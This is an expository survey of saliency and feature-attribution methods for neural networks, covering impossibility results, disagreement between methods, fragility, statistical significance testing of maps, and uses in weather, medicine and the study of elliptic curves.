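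The baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

For a model $f$ with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of how $f$ behaves between those values. Each of the four models below is linear between the listed points and continues past 1 with the same slope.

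| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(1)$ | Attribution | Near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| D | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | Rises, exactly as A does |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution, but raising the feature would increase A's output, decrease B's and leave C's unchanged. Models A and D are identical near the input but have attributions of opposite sign. With more features, the proof uses models that depend on only one of them, so linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both, because its function can still change shape farther away.

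"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The rule may involve chance. The theorem limits its success on the least favourable model of each kind:

$$\min_{f\ \text{rising}} \Pr(\text{answer ``rising''}) \;+\; \min_{f\ \text{falling}} \Pr(\text{answer ``falling''}) \;\le\; 1$$

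A and B give the rule the same attribution, so it answers "rising" with the same probability $q$ for both. It is right about A with probability $q$ and about B with probability $1 - q$, and these always sum to 1. No rule can therefore beat a coin flip, which scores 0.5 + 0.5, or always answering "rising", which scores 1 + 0.

This is a worst-case result. It does not show that attributions are random or that they divide the output incorrectly, and it doesn't apply when the user knows more about the model, for instance that it is nearly linear. To study the average case, Bilodeau and colleagues used the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable range of baselines, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of change at $x = 1$ between 25% and 50% of the time.

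They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. For each test example, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular tasks, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near the input) did much better.

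On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. This part of the experiment treated single pixels as features, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region, so it may understate how useful image maps are, though the theorem also extends to groups of features.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient always shows whether the output responds. Contrary to a common view, this makes it better suited than integrated gradients to questions about small changes. Integrated gradients accounts for the whole output, which the plain gradient does not, but this makes each attribution depend on the model's behaviour far from the input, which is irrelevant to such questions.

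### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task exactly and then running the model on inputs that settle it. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can ever move the output by $\epsilon$ or more. Suppose also that the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. An effect of size $\epsilon$ then cannot hide in an arbitrarily narrow range, so random trials will eventually find it. With $n$ trials, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

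$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, a feature change of 0.05 and an output change of 0.01, the fraction is 0.4, and five trials give a detection probability of 92%. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

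That is practical for one suspected watermark, but not for every group of pixels in a photograph, so someone has to choose which features to test. There are more efficient ways to alter inputs, including random masks such as those in RISE, but nobody has established which tasks they are guaranteed to work for.

### Correlated features and retrained models

Two other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features cannot represent some very simple functions, even with just one group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results, which overlooks their direct test, although that test does not produce a map.

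*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features. The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which is that equally good models can rank the same features differently.

Two thermometers mounted side by side illustrate the argument. One training run produces a network that relies mostly on the left thermometer, and another produces an equally accurate network that relies mostly on the right. An importance ranking that is faithful to each network changes between runs, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. Calling the thermometers equally important favors neither but leaves them unranked. The core proof is four lines long, and its developers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

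A partial remedy is to average attributions over several trained models, which gives correlated features similar credit. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models. The average is useful for learning which measurements help with a task, but it is less suitable for auditing a particular network, because that network may rely almost entirely on one of the correlated features.

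### When methods disagree

Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict.

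Nearly all the practitioners interviewed judged whether explanations disagreed by comparing the top features, their order and their signs. They ignored differences in the attribution values because they knew that methods use different scales. One participant described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Consider two made-up explanations of a loan decision:

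| Rank | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Postcode (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Debt (−) |

They share income and debt, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement also requires the same position, which only income has, so it is 1/3. Sign agreement requires the same sign, which only debt has, so it is also 1/3. Signed rank agreement requires both, which neither feature has, so it is 0. The other two measures compare the order of features that the user selects, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair.

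The researchers applied these measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed across model types and kinds of data. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

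Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods are meant for different questions, as in the investment example. More worryingly, the study found that most users had no principled way to decide which question they were asking. For example, a bank advising an applicant needs to know what would change the decision, while a bank explaining a refusal needs to know what separated the applicant from a stated comparison case.

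*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods a training objective. This changes the model so that the methods agree more about it, but their explanations may still be wrong. Agreement between methods was a poor guide to correctness in the film-review experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that two nearly identical inputs with the same predicted label can have very different maps. They attributed this to the large number of input features and the network's non-linearity.

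The earlier two-feature function is non-linear at its ReLU boundary. With $x_2 = 1$, moving $x_1$ across this boundary from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the output only from 0.50 to 0.52, but changes which feature has the larger gradient. An image network has many such boundaries, and changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up over thousands of pixels and move the input across many of them.

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that maps are meaningless. A method that gave the same map on both sides of the boundary would be less accurate about immediate sensitivity. However, it is a mistake to treat either map as a description of how the model handles this kind of input in general. Anyone making that broader claim should check that the pattern persists when the input changes by as much as the normal measurement error. Fragility also matters for audits, because someone with an interest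 in the result could prepare inputs whose maps show nothing suspicious.

### Whether maps help anyone improve a model

Engineers also object, on more practical grounds, that saliency maps have seldom helped anyone fix a model. A map shows which parts of existing inputs affect the output, and a developer can often learn the same thing by looking at which test cases the model gets wrong. The two best repairs described so far partly support the objection. Maps exposed the source tags on the horse pictures and one network's reliance on gender to tell doctors from nurses. But a count of the men and women in the training photographs would also have revealed the gender imbalance, if someone had thought to make one. In the chest X-ray study, maps hardly improved error detection.

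In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that explanations rarely influence real work because researchers keep inventing methods before settling what an explanation is for, which properties it needs, how to evaluate it and who will act on it. They want the field to settle these questions first, though they don't call for a halt to new methods. In one of their examples, a map correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram, but if the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map adds nothing to the diagnosis or to the decision about what to do next.

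Their evidence comes from two surveys. In the first, the researchers used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, 11% included a user study, and 56% claimed to include a faithfulness test. These figures are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

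The second survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it had rigorous research behind it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
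| Found the explanations significantly helpful | 44.1% |
| Found them moderately helpful | 32.4% |

Together, the last two rows cover about three quarters of the respondents, which fits poorly with the claim that explanations rarely influence real work. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that this survey cannot show whether explanations are useful. It is better evidence that people use explanations without knowing how to check them.

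Deep learning advanced through trial and error, with theory following later, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability is different because it has no measure of progress as clear as better predictions. They suggest a five-point checklist for papers: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that fits the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with the intended users. They exempt research on a model's internals that aims at scientific understanding. A mathematician who uses saliency to look for a formula has much the same aim, so the first three points still apply, but a user study would add little.

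### Maps as a source of hypotheses

The best reply to the engineers is that a map can be useful even if nobody should trust it by itself, because it is an easy way to decide what to test. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) develops this argument for science, where researchers often use a model to learn about a natural phenomenon. On this view, an imperfect explanation of the model can still be useful if it leads to claims that researchers can test without the model.

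Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Attribution and attention maps of the best network highlighted nerve structures and two cell types other than beta cells, although beta cells produce insulin and would be expected to be the most informative. The maps also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of cells that release insulin and other hormones. In statistical models that accounted for age, sex, body mass index and other factors, the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

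The measured distances support this finding, and they would support it just as strongly if the idea had come from a guess. They support only an association, and it remains a hypothesis that substances released by fat cells affect the islets. A network can also rely on a feature only because it cancels noise in another feature (such a feature is called a suppressor variable), so a bright spot need not correspond to anything involved in the disease.

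Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study. He also cites Bilodeau and colleagues as evidence that methods designed for a particular task are more reliable than general-purpose ones. That claim goes further than their results, because their experiments compared only general-purpose methods and their guarantee covers only exhaustive direct testing.

One successful example does not show that maps are good at generating hypotheses, because researchers rarely publish the failures. A fairer test would compare the ten features that a map ranks highest with ten chosen at random or by simple correlation with the label. Researchers would run the same follow-up experiment on every feature and count how many it confirms in each group. If the map's features are confirmed no more often than the others, a researcher who relied on the map may have wasted months in the laboratory.

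## Testing whether a pattern in the maps is due to chance

Before a laboratory spends months studying the features that a map ranks highest, it can run a much quicker calculation to check whether chance alone would produce such a ranking. This calculation requires many maps, a sound way to combine them and a precise definition of "chance".

### Averaging maps

Averaging maps across inputs makes sense only if each position means the same thing in every input. A cell on a weather grid always covers the same place, and a given position in aligned DNA sequences is always the same distance from the start of the gene. Averaging doesn't make sense for photographs of dogs, because the nose is in a different position in each one.

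Researchers can sometimes align the images themselves. In *Using Machine Learning and Model Interpretation and Visualization Techniques to Gain Physical Insights in Atmospheric Science*, Lagerquist, McGovern and Gagne (2020) trained a convolutional network to predict whether a thunderstorm would produce a tornado within the next hour. They centred every radar image on its storm and rotated it so that the storm moved to the right. Tornadoes usually occur on a storm's right-rear flank, which the rotation puts in the same part of every image.

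The type of average matters too. Suppose a feature's saliency for four inputs is 3, −1, −1 and −1.

| Average | Calculation | Result | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | (3 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 | 0 | Any effect at all, because opposite signs cancel |
| Absolute | (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 1.5 | The direction of the effect |
| Squared | (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 3 | The direction, and the fact that one input supplies three quarters of the total |

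The squared averages are also the diagonal entries of the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which input directions a network is sensitive to.

Averages of absolute or squared saliency values are above zero even for pure noise. If the values are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average absolute value is about 0.8 however many inputs there are. We therefore can't tell whether a positive average reflects a real pattern without comparing it with the average that meaningless maps would give.

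### Three sources of variation

An average map can change for three reasons, and each needs its own error bar.

| What varies | How to measure it | Question the error bar answers |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Resample the test inputs and average again | Would this network show the same pattern on other inputs of the same kind? |
| The training run | Retrain with new random seeds and data splits | Would another network trained this way show the same pattern? |
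| The method | Repeat the calculation with new random noise or masks | Would the same program give the same map again? |

The usual way to resample inputs is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of the same size from the existing inputs, with repeats allowed. In *Significance-tested and physically constrained interpretation of a deep-learning model for tornadoes* (2020), Lagerquist, McGovern and colleagues used 1,000 such draws to rank weather variables. They shuffled the values of one variable at a time among storms and checked whether performance dropped significantly more for one variable than for the next.

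More inputs shrink the bootstrap error bar, and more noisy copies make SmoothGrad more repeatable, but neither reduces the differences between training runs, which can be large. For the dissertation *Reliability of Neural Networks as Diagnostic Tools for Information Extraction* (2026), Wörl trained 30 networks of the same design on the same photographs from ten classes. Their accuracies were all between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their gradient maps for the same picture differed so much that in some cases the highlighted areas hardly overlapped.

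Wörl summarized the differences as a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average map over the networks, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation at each pixel, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. For plain gradients, the ratio was 0.44 to 0.59 across three network designs and two collections of photographs. So the part of a map that changed from one training run to the next was roughly twice as large as the part that stayed the same. For the design used in the 30-network experiment, SHAP did worse, at 0.39, and Grad-CAM on the last layers did much better, at 2.4.

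Fixing the starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, because other random choices remained, such as the order of the training examples. Averaging the maps of 30 networks improves the ratio much more, by a factor of about $\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5. Researchers who want to learn about the data rather than about one network therefore need to compute error bars across several retrainings, as a study of knots did with ten.

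Wörl also trained 40 networks to predict satellite images of clouds from atmospheric data. The ratio often exceeded 2 for humidity, temperature and cloud water, which Wörl takes as a sign that maps are more stable in this task than in photograph classification. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the cloud analysis dropped the signs before averaging. Normally distributed noise alone gives a ratio of about 0.2 for 30 networks when the signs are kept and about 1.3 when they are dropped, though 1.3 is still clearly below 2.

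In a related experiment with 25 cloud networks, some of the networks had noticeable saliency more than 15 km above the ground, but it tended to vanish when Wörl averaged over all of them. Someone with only one of those networks might have looked for a physical explanation for a pattern that came from a single training run.

### A permutation test, step by step

A permutation test shuffles the data to estimate what chance would produce. Suppose a researcher has three maps from a trained network and three from the same network with random weights. At one grid point, the trained network's values are 5, 6 and 7, and the random network's values are 1, 2 and 3.

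1. Choose a measure of the pattern. Here it is the difference between the two averages, 6 − 2 = 4.
2. Put all six maps in one pile and deal them at random into two groups of three.
3. Compute the difference between the averages of the new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. With six maps there are only 20 possible deals, so the researcher can try them all.
5. Find the share of deals with a difference at least as large as the real one in either direction. This is the p-value.

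Only two of the 20 ways to assign the six maps to the two groups give a difference of 4 or −4, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With three maps per group, the p-value cannot be lower, no matter how different the two networks are.

For larger sets, a program draws $B$ random deals. If $b$ of them are at least as extreme as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

The null hypothesis is the claim that the test tries to refute. In this example it is that trained and random networks produce interchangeable maps. Shuffling something else tests a different claim:

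| What the researcher shuffles | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Maps between a trained and a randomized network | The learned weights make no difference to the maps |
| Maps between two classes of input | The network has the same pattern of sensitivity for both classes |
| The sign of each whole map | Saliency has no consistent direction |
| The training labels, with a new network trained after each shuffle | The inputs carry no information about the labels |

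The last option is by far the most expensive, because each shuffle costs a training run.

Each map should be shuffled as a whole. Neighbouring grid points tend to have similar values, so chance produces patches as well as isolated dots. Shuffling each point separately would break up the patches and make a patch in the real maps look rarer than it is. For the same reason, inputs that are nearly identical should stay in the same group when shuffled. In the tornado data, each example is one storm at one moment, and the radar data come every five minutes. If several examples come from the same storm, treating them as independent can make the p-value too small.

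### Thousands of tests at once

Testing each pixel in a 10,000-pixel map requires 10,000 tests. If none of the pixels matters and the researcher marks every pixel with a p-value below 0.05, about 500 pixels will be marked by chance. If another 1,000 pixels do matter and the test finds all of them, about a third of the roughly 1,500 marks are false.

Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, complains that climate researchers routinely ignore the problem of points that appear significant by chance. Stippling means the dots that mark significant points on weather maps. False marks tend to form patches because neighbouring points are correlated, and a patch can look like a physical structure that needs an explanation.

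The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 pixels, the threshold becomes 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false mark at 5% or less. This threshold is so strict that permutation tests need a lot of computation. With 10,000 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.0001, and at least 200,000 shuffles are needed for any pixel to pass.

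Another approach is to test the map as a whole, but this doesn't show where the pattern is. *Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses when conducting multiple tests with climatological data* (Ventura, Paciorek and Risbey, 2004) describes a search for 51-year trends in a climate index at 3,024 locations in the northern hemisphere. A test of the whole field gave a p-value below 0.001 but, as Ventura and colleagues point out, didn't show which locations had changed, which was what the researchers wanted to know.

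They recommend controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false marks among all marks. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false marks that the researcher accepts. It then marks every test up to that rank. Take ten tests with $q = 0.05$, where the five p-values not shown are all above 0.2:

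| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | No |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 | No |

The largest rank that meets its limit is 3, so the procedure marks the first three tests, including the one at rank 2. Testing each p-value against 0.05 would have marked five, and Bonferroni's correction would have marked only one. Wilks reports that correlation between neighbouring grid points has only a modest effect on the procedure.

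### Significance maps of a tornado network

The tornado network takes a radar image of 32 by 32 by 12 grid points with four variables at each point, along with a vertical profile of the surrounding air. Lagerquist and colleagues computed the gradient of the tornado probability for the 100 "best hits", the tornado-producing storms with the highest predicted probabilities (99.2% on average). The averaged map was strongest on the right-rear flank of the storm. The probability rose with the strength of the radar echo, especially at a height of 10 km, and with the rotation of the wind, especially at 2 km.

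The group tested this pattern by comparing it with dummy maps based on the checks of Adebayo and colleagues. They made one set with an untrained edge detector and another by randomizing the weights of one layer. They converted the saliency values to ranks so the test would compare the shapes of the maps rather than their overall strength. Then they shuffled whole maps between the real and dummy sets 10,000 times. They marked a grid value if the difference before shuffling lay outside the middle 95% of the shuffled differences.

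The later presentation, by Lagerquist and colleagues, added a network trained on randomized labels, the 100 "worst misses" and a version of the test for Grad-CAM. The worst misses were the tornado-producing storms with the lowest predicted probabilities, 8.6% on average. Here is the share of values that got a mark:

| Maps | Edge detector | Randomized layer | Randomized labels |
|---|---|---|---|
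| Gradient, best hits | 20% | 23% | 16% |
| Gradient, worst misses | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Grad-CAM, best hits | 66% | 69% | 81% |
| Grad-CAM, worst misses | 65% | 65% | 74% |

The false discovery rate still needs explicit control, although Lagerquist and colleagues argue that shuffling whole maps makes this unnecessary by preserving the correlations. Shuffling makes each p-value more accurate, but the test still compares each grid value only with its own shuffled differences, so on average it will mark 5% of the values for which the null hypothesis is true. If it marks 20% of all values, up to a quarter of the marks could be false, and if it marks 16%, nearly a third could be. For Grad-CAM it marks less than 8%, so an even larger share could be false.

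The existing shuffles could have provided a correction with almost no extra computation. For each shuffle, a program records the largest difference anywhere in the map. It then marks only the differences in the unshuffled data that exceed 95% of these maxima, which limits the chance of any false mark to about 5%.

The marks show where the trained network's map differs from a dummy map, not where the network is most sensitive. Above 2 km, the edge detector reproduced most of the map's shape, so few points there were marked. The network may still rely on the unmarked points, since the core of a storm stands out to an edge detector and also matters for tornadoes. Grad-CAM's higher shares of marked points do not prove that it is more faithful. Its maps are coarse and smooth, so any difference from a dummy map is likely to cover a large area.

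Lagerquist and colleagues conclude that the maps seem to reflect physical relationships that the network learned. The test supports part of this conclusion, that the learned weights affect the shape of the maps. The evidence that the relationships are physical is their agreement with meteorology. For example, Lagerquist reports in *Using Deep Learning to Improve Prediction and Understanding of High-impact Weather* that the interpretation methods suggested a rear-flank downdraft with too much precipitation can prevent a tornado, as some earlier research had found.

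### Testing a region that the map chose

A different problem arises when a researcher uses a map to choose a region and then tests that region on the same data. In an image of 10,000 pixels of pure noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 100 brightest pixels average about 2.7. The average of 100 pixels chosen in advance would almost always lie within 0.3 of zero, so the bright region would appear overwhelmingly significant in an ordinary test. Saliency maps can lead to the same error if the network responds to brightness.

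With many inputs, it is easy to choose the region on one half of the data and test it on the other half. A single image can't be split this way, so *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) instead uses selective inference, which corrects the p-value for the fact that the region was chosen using the same image.

Suppose a researcher tests a measurement only if it exceeds 2, and it comes out at 2.1. If the measurement is pure noise from the normal distribution above, the chance of a value of 2.1 or more is 0.018, which looks significant. But the researcher would never have tested a value below 2, so the corrected p-value counts only noise values above 2. About 79% of those are also above 2.1, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.79. A measurement of 4 would still be convincing, with a corrected p-value of 0.0014.

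For an image, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map and keep the pixels above a threshold as the salient region.
2. Measure the difference in average brightness between this region and the same region of a reference image, such as the brain scan of a healthy person.
3. Vary that difference while keeping everything else about the two images fixed, and find all the values for which the map would select exactly the same region.
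4. Among these values only, compute the probability that noise would give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Step 3 is feasible for many convolutional networks because their weighted sums and ReLUs make every output piecewise linear. As the brightness difference changes, each map value follows a series of straight lines, so a program can calculate exactly where the value crosses the threshold. Step 3 would be infeasible for an arbitrary function.

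In one brain scan without a tumour, the uncorrected p-value for the salient region was 0.00, while the p-value from Miwa and colleagues' selective test was 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. They also ran simulations with pure noise, in which the selective test kept false positives at the intended 5% and the uncorrected test did not. Bonferroni's correction controlled false positives too, but it had to account for every region the map could have highlighted. Even a 256-pixel image has $2^{256}$ such regions, so the correction missed most of the real differences that the selective test could detect.

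The simulations use noise that is normal, has a known size and is independent from pixel to pixel, as the method assumes. Real scans may not meet these conditions. Healthy brains also differ in anatomy, so a small p-value could reflect only a difference in shape between the patient's brain and the reference brain.

The null hypothesis is about the brightness of the images, not how the network uses it. If a network with random weights happened to pick a region containing a tumour, that region could also get a small p-value. The method can show that a selected region really differs from the reference, but not that the difference influenced the prediction.

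Researchers have since extended the approach to other models. In 2024, Shiraishi and colleagues developed a test for attention maps in vision transformers, and *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) covers networks whose inputs are graphs. The Python package *si4onnx* (2025) supports selective inference in deep learning.

### What a small p-value does not show

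A p-value of 0.01 means that a result at least this extreme would have a 1% probability if the null hypothesis were true. This is different from a 1% probability that the pattern is due to chance. In the example with 11,000 pixels, every marked pixel had a p-value below 0.05, yet a third of them were false positives.

A small effect can have a small p-value if there are enough inputs. Suppose a feature has an average saliency of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across 10,000 inputs. The standard error is 0.002, so the average is five standard errors from zero and the p-value is below one in a million. If other features in the same units have an average saliency of 1, this one hardly affects the network's output. A significance map should therefore show the size of each value as well as whether it is statistically significant.

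A statistically significant pattern doesn't show that the saliency method is faithful to the model. For example, the absolute values of input-times-gradient maps follow the shape of the input even in a random network. If all the inputs are handwritten digits in the centre of the frame, the average absolute value will be consistently larger in the centre than at the edges. This difference will be highly significant in a statistical test, but a comparison with maps from a randomized network will show that training had little to do with it.

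## Following saliency through training

Randomizing a network's weights shows whether training affected a map, but not when a pattern appeared or what came before it. Researchers find that out by computing the same map at a series of training checkpoints. *COSE* (2023), which proposes a way to grade saliency methods, uses checkpoints as a more realistic version of the randomization test, on the grounds that maps should change as the network learns. The same series can show how the network learns, provided only the network changes between maps.

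### The procedure

1. Save the network before training starts and then at regular intervals, most often near the beginning, when it changes fastest.
2. Choose a set of test inputs that training never uses, and keep it fixed.
3. Compute the same map at every checkpoint, with the same output, baseline and treatment of signs.
4. Average the maps within groups and divide each average by its largest absolute value. Keep the undivided values too.
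5. Plot the results next to the accuracy at each checkpoint.
6. Repeat the averaging with groups that can't change during training, such as the true classes.
7. Train again with new random seeds and see whether the sequence recurs.

Dividing each saliency map by its largest value makes the maps' shapes comparable but discards their magnitude. A map of (1, 2) at epoch 3 and a map of (10, 20) at epoch 50 both become (0.5, 1), although the network is ten times as sensitive at epoch 50. And if only the largest value doubles, every other value appears to halve.

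When inputs are grouped by the class the network predicts, a group's average saliency can change during training even if no input's saliency does. Suppose training alters only the constants in the last layer, which leaves every gradient unchanged. At first the network puts 10 inputs in class A, each with a saliency of 1 for some feature. Later it adds 30 more, each with a saliency of 3, and the average for class A rises from 1 to 2.5.

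Saliency can also develop differently from one training run to the next. Yi, Grøvik and colleagues (2019), in *MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation*, trained networks to outline brain tumours using four types of MRI scan. For each type, they summed the absolute gradient of the loss and kept a running total during training. Four runs that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the examples gave different curves. The runs agreed much better when they randomly blanked out whole scan types during training. The totals for three types rose at similar rates, while the fourth, FLAIR, lagged behind. A direct test supported the maps, since leaving out FLAIR at test time lowered a detection score only from 45 to 44, while leaving out the most important type lowered it to 37.

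The drawback of a running total is that it never falls. A feature with a saliency of 5 for two epochs and 0 for the next eight has the same total as one with a saliency of 1 for all ten. Separate maps at each checkpoint distinguish the two features.

### Ranks, traces and Mestre–Nagao sums

The elliptic-curve study by Bieri and colleagues follows most of this procedure, but understanding its results requires some number theory. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational solutions, and a curve of any higher rank has infinitely many. He, Lee and colleagues (2026) give two similar-looking examples in *Murmurations*. The curve $y^2 + y = x^3 + x^2 + x$ has only the solutions (0, 0) and (0, −1), so its rank is 0. The curve $y^2 + y = x^3 - x$ has infinitely many, including (1/4, −5/8), and its rank is 1. No known algorithm provably finds the rank of every curve.

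Counting solutions modulo a prime $p$ is much easier. A solution is then a pair of whole numbers from 0 to $p - 1$ for which both sides leave the same remainder on division by $p$. The Frobenius trace compares the count with $p + 1$:

$$a_p = p + 1 - \#E_p$$

Here $\#E_p$ is the number of solutions plus one point "at infinity". The rank-1 curve above has 16 solutions modulo 11, so its trace is $12 - 17 = -5$. The network's input for each prime is the rescaled trace $\tilde a_p$, which is the trace divided by $2\sqrt{p}$, or about −0.75 for this curve at $p = 11$.

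Curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions modulo primes, and therefore more negative traces. The Mestre–Nagao sum uses this tendency to estimate the rank:

$$\frac{1}{\log b}\sum_{p \le b}\frac{\log p}{p}\,a_p \;=\; \frac{2}{\log b}\sum_{p \le b}\frac{\log p}{\sqrt{p}}\,\tilde a_p$$

The sum runs over all primes up to a bound $b$. For the rescaled traces, the factor $\log(p)/\sqrt{p}$ is always positive and is largest at $p = 7$, where it is 0.74. It falls to 0.46 at 101 and to 0.09 just below 10,000, so the small primes get the most weight.

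### Murmurations and their discovery

A different pattern appears when the average runs over many curves at a single prime. The curves must be of similar complexity, as measured by the conductor, a whole number whose prime factors are exactly the primes at which the curve's equation degenerates. He and colleagues also separate even ranks from odd ones. These are some of their averages for conductors from 200 to 400, where curves with identical traces count once:

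| Prime | Average $a_p$, even rank | Average $a_p$, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.266 | −0.605 |
| 13 | 0.770 | −2.263 |
| 29 | 0.039 | −0.974 |
| 53 | −1.484 | 1.505 |
| 97 | 0.703 | −1.789 |

At the prime 13, the odd-rank curves have more solutions on average, as the usual tendency would suggest. At 53 they have fewer, and at 97 they have more again. These oscillating averages are called murmurations, after flocks of starlings. The wave stretches in proportion to the conductor, so its peaks and crossings stay in the same places when plotted against $p$ divided by the conductor.

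He, Lee and colleagues (2022) reported the pattern in *Murmurations of elliptic curves* after using fairly simple machine learning. One tool was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of features that varies most across a dataset, without using labels. They applied it to 564 traces per curve, for conductors from 5,000 to 10,000. It separated curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1, and its weights oscillated along the primes. The group had also found that a linear classifier could predict ranks from traces, which suggested that the ranks had different centres in the data. These centres are the averages in the table.

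Thomas Oliver, one of the discoverers, said the team understood only later that the oscillations found by machine learning were the murmurations. University of Westminster (2024) repeats his remark from Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve 'Murmurations' Found With AI Take Flight* (2024).

Mathematicians have explained the waves only in part. In *Murmurations and explicit formulas*, Cowan (2023) starts from an identity that links a curve's traces to the zeros of its L-function, which is built from all the traces. Averaging the identity over many curves produces waves if the zeros follow a regular pattern, but the argument ignores an error term that nobody has controlled. Nina Zubrilina has proved that similar averages converge for a much larger family of objects, of which elliptic curves are a thin subset, as Sawin and Sutherland (2025) explain in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by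 height*. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) states that nobody has yet proved a formula for the waves for elliptic curves themselves.

### Four datasets of curves

Bieri and colleagues trained separate networks on curves from four conductor ranges. In each range, they used 80% of the curves for training, 10% to decide when to stop training, and 10% to measure accuracy. For each of the three higher ranges, they trained one network on the primes below 10,000 and another on all primes up to the top of the range.

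| Conductors | Curves | Accuracy, primes below 10,000 | Accuracy, primes up to the conductor | Features in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | 36,837 | 99.81% | Same network | 1,229 |
| 100,000 to 110,000 | 39,667 | 99.27% | 98.54% | 10,453 |
| 200,000 to 210,000 | 38,905 | 98.74% | 97.53% | 18,807 |
| 300,000 to 310,000 | 36,742 | 98.34% | 96.63% | 26,800 |

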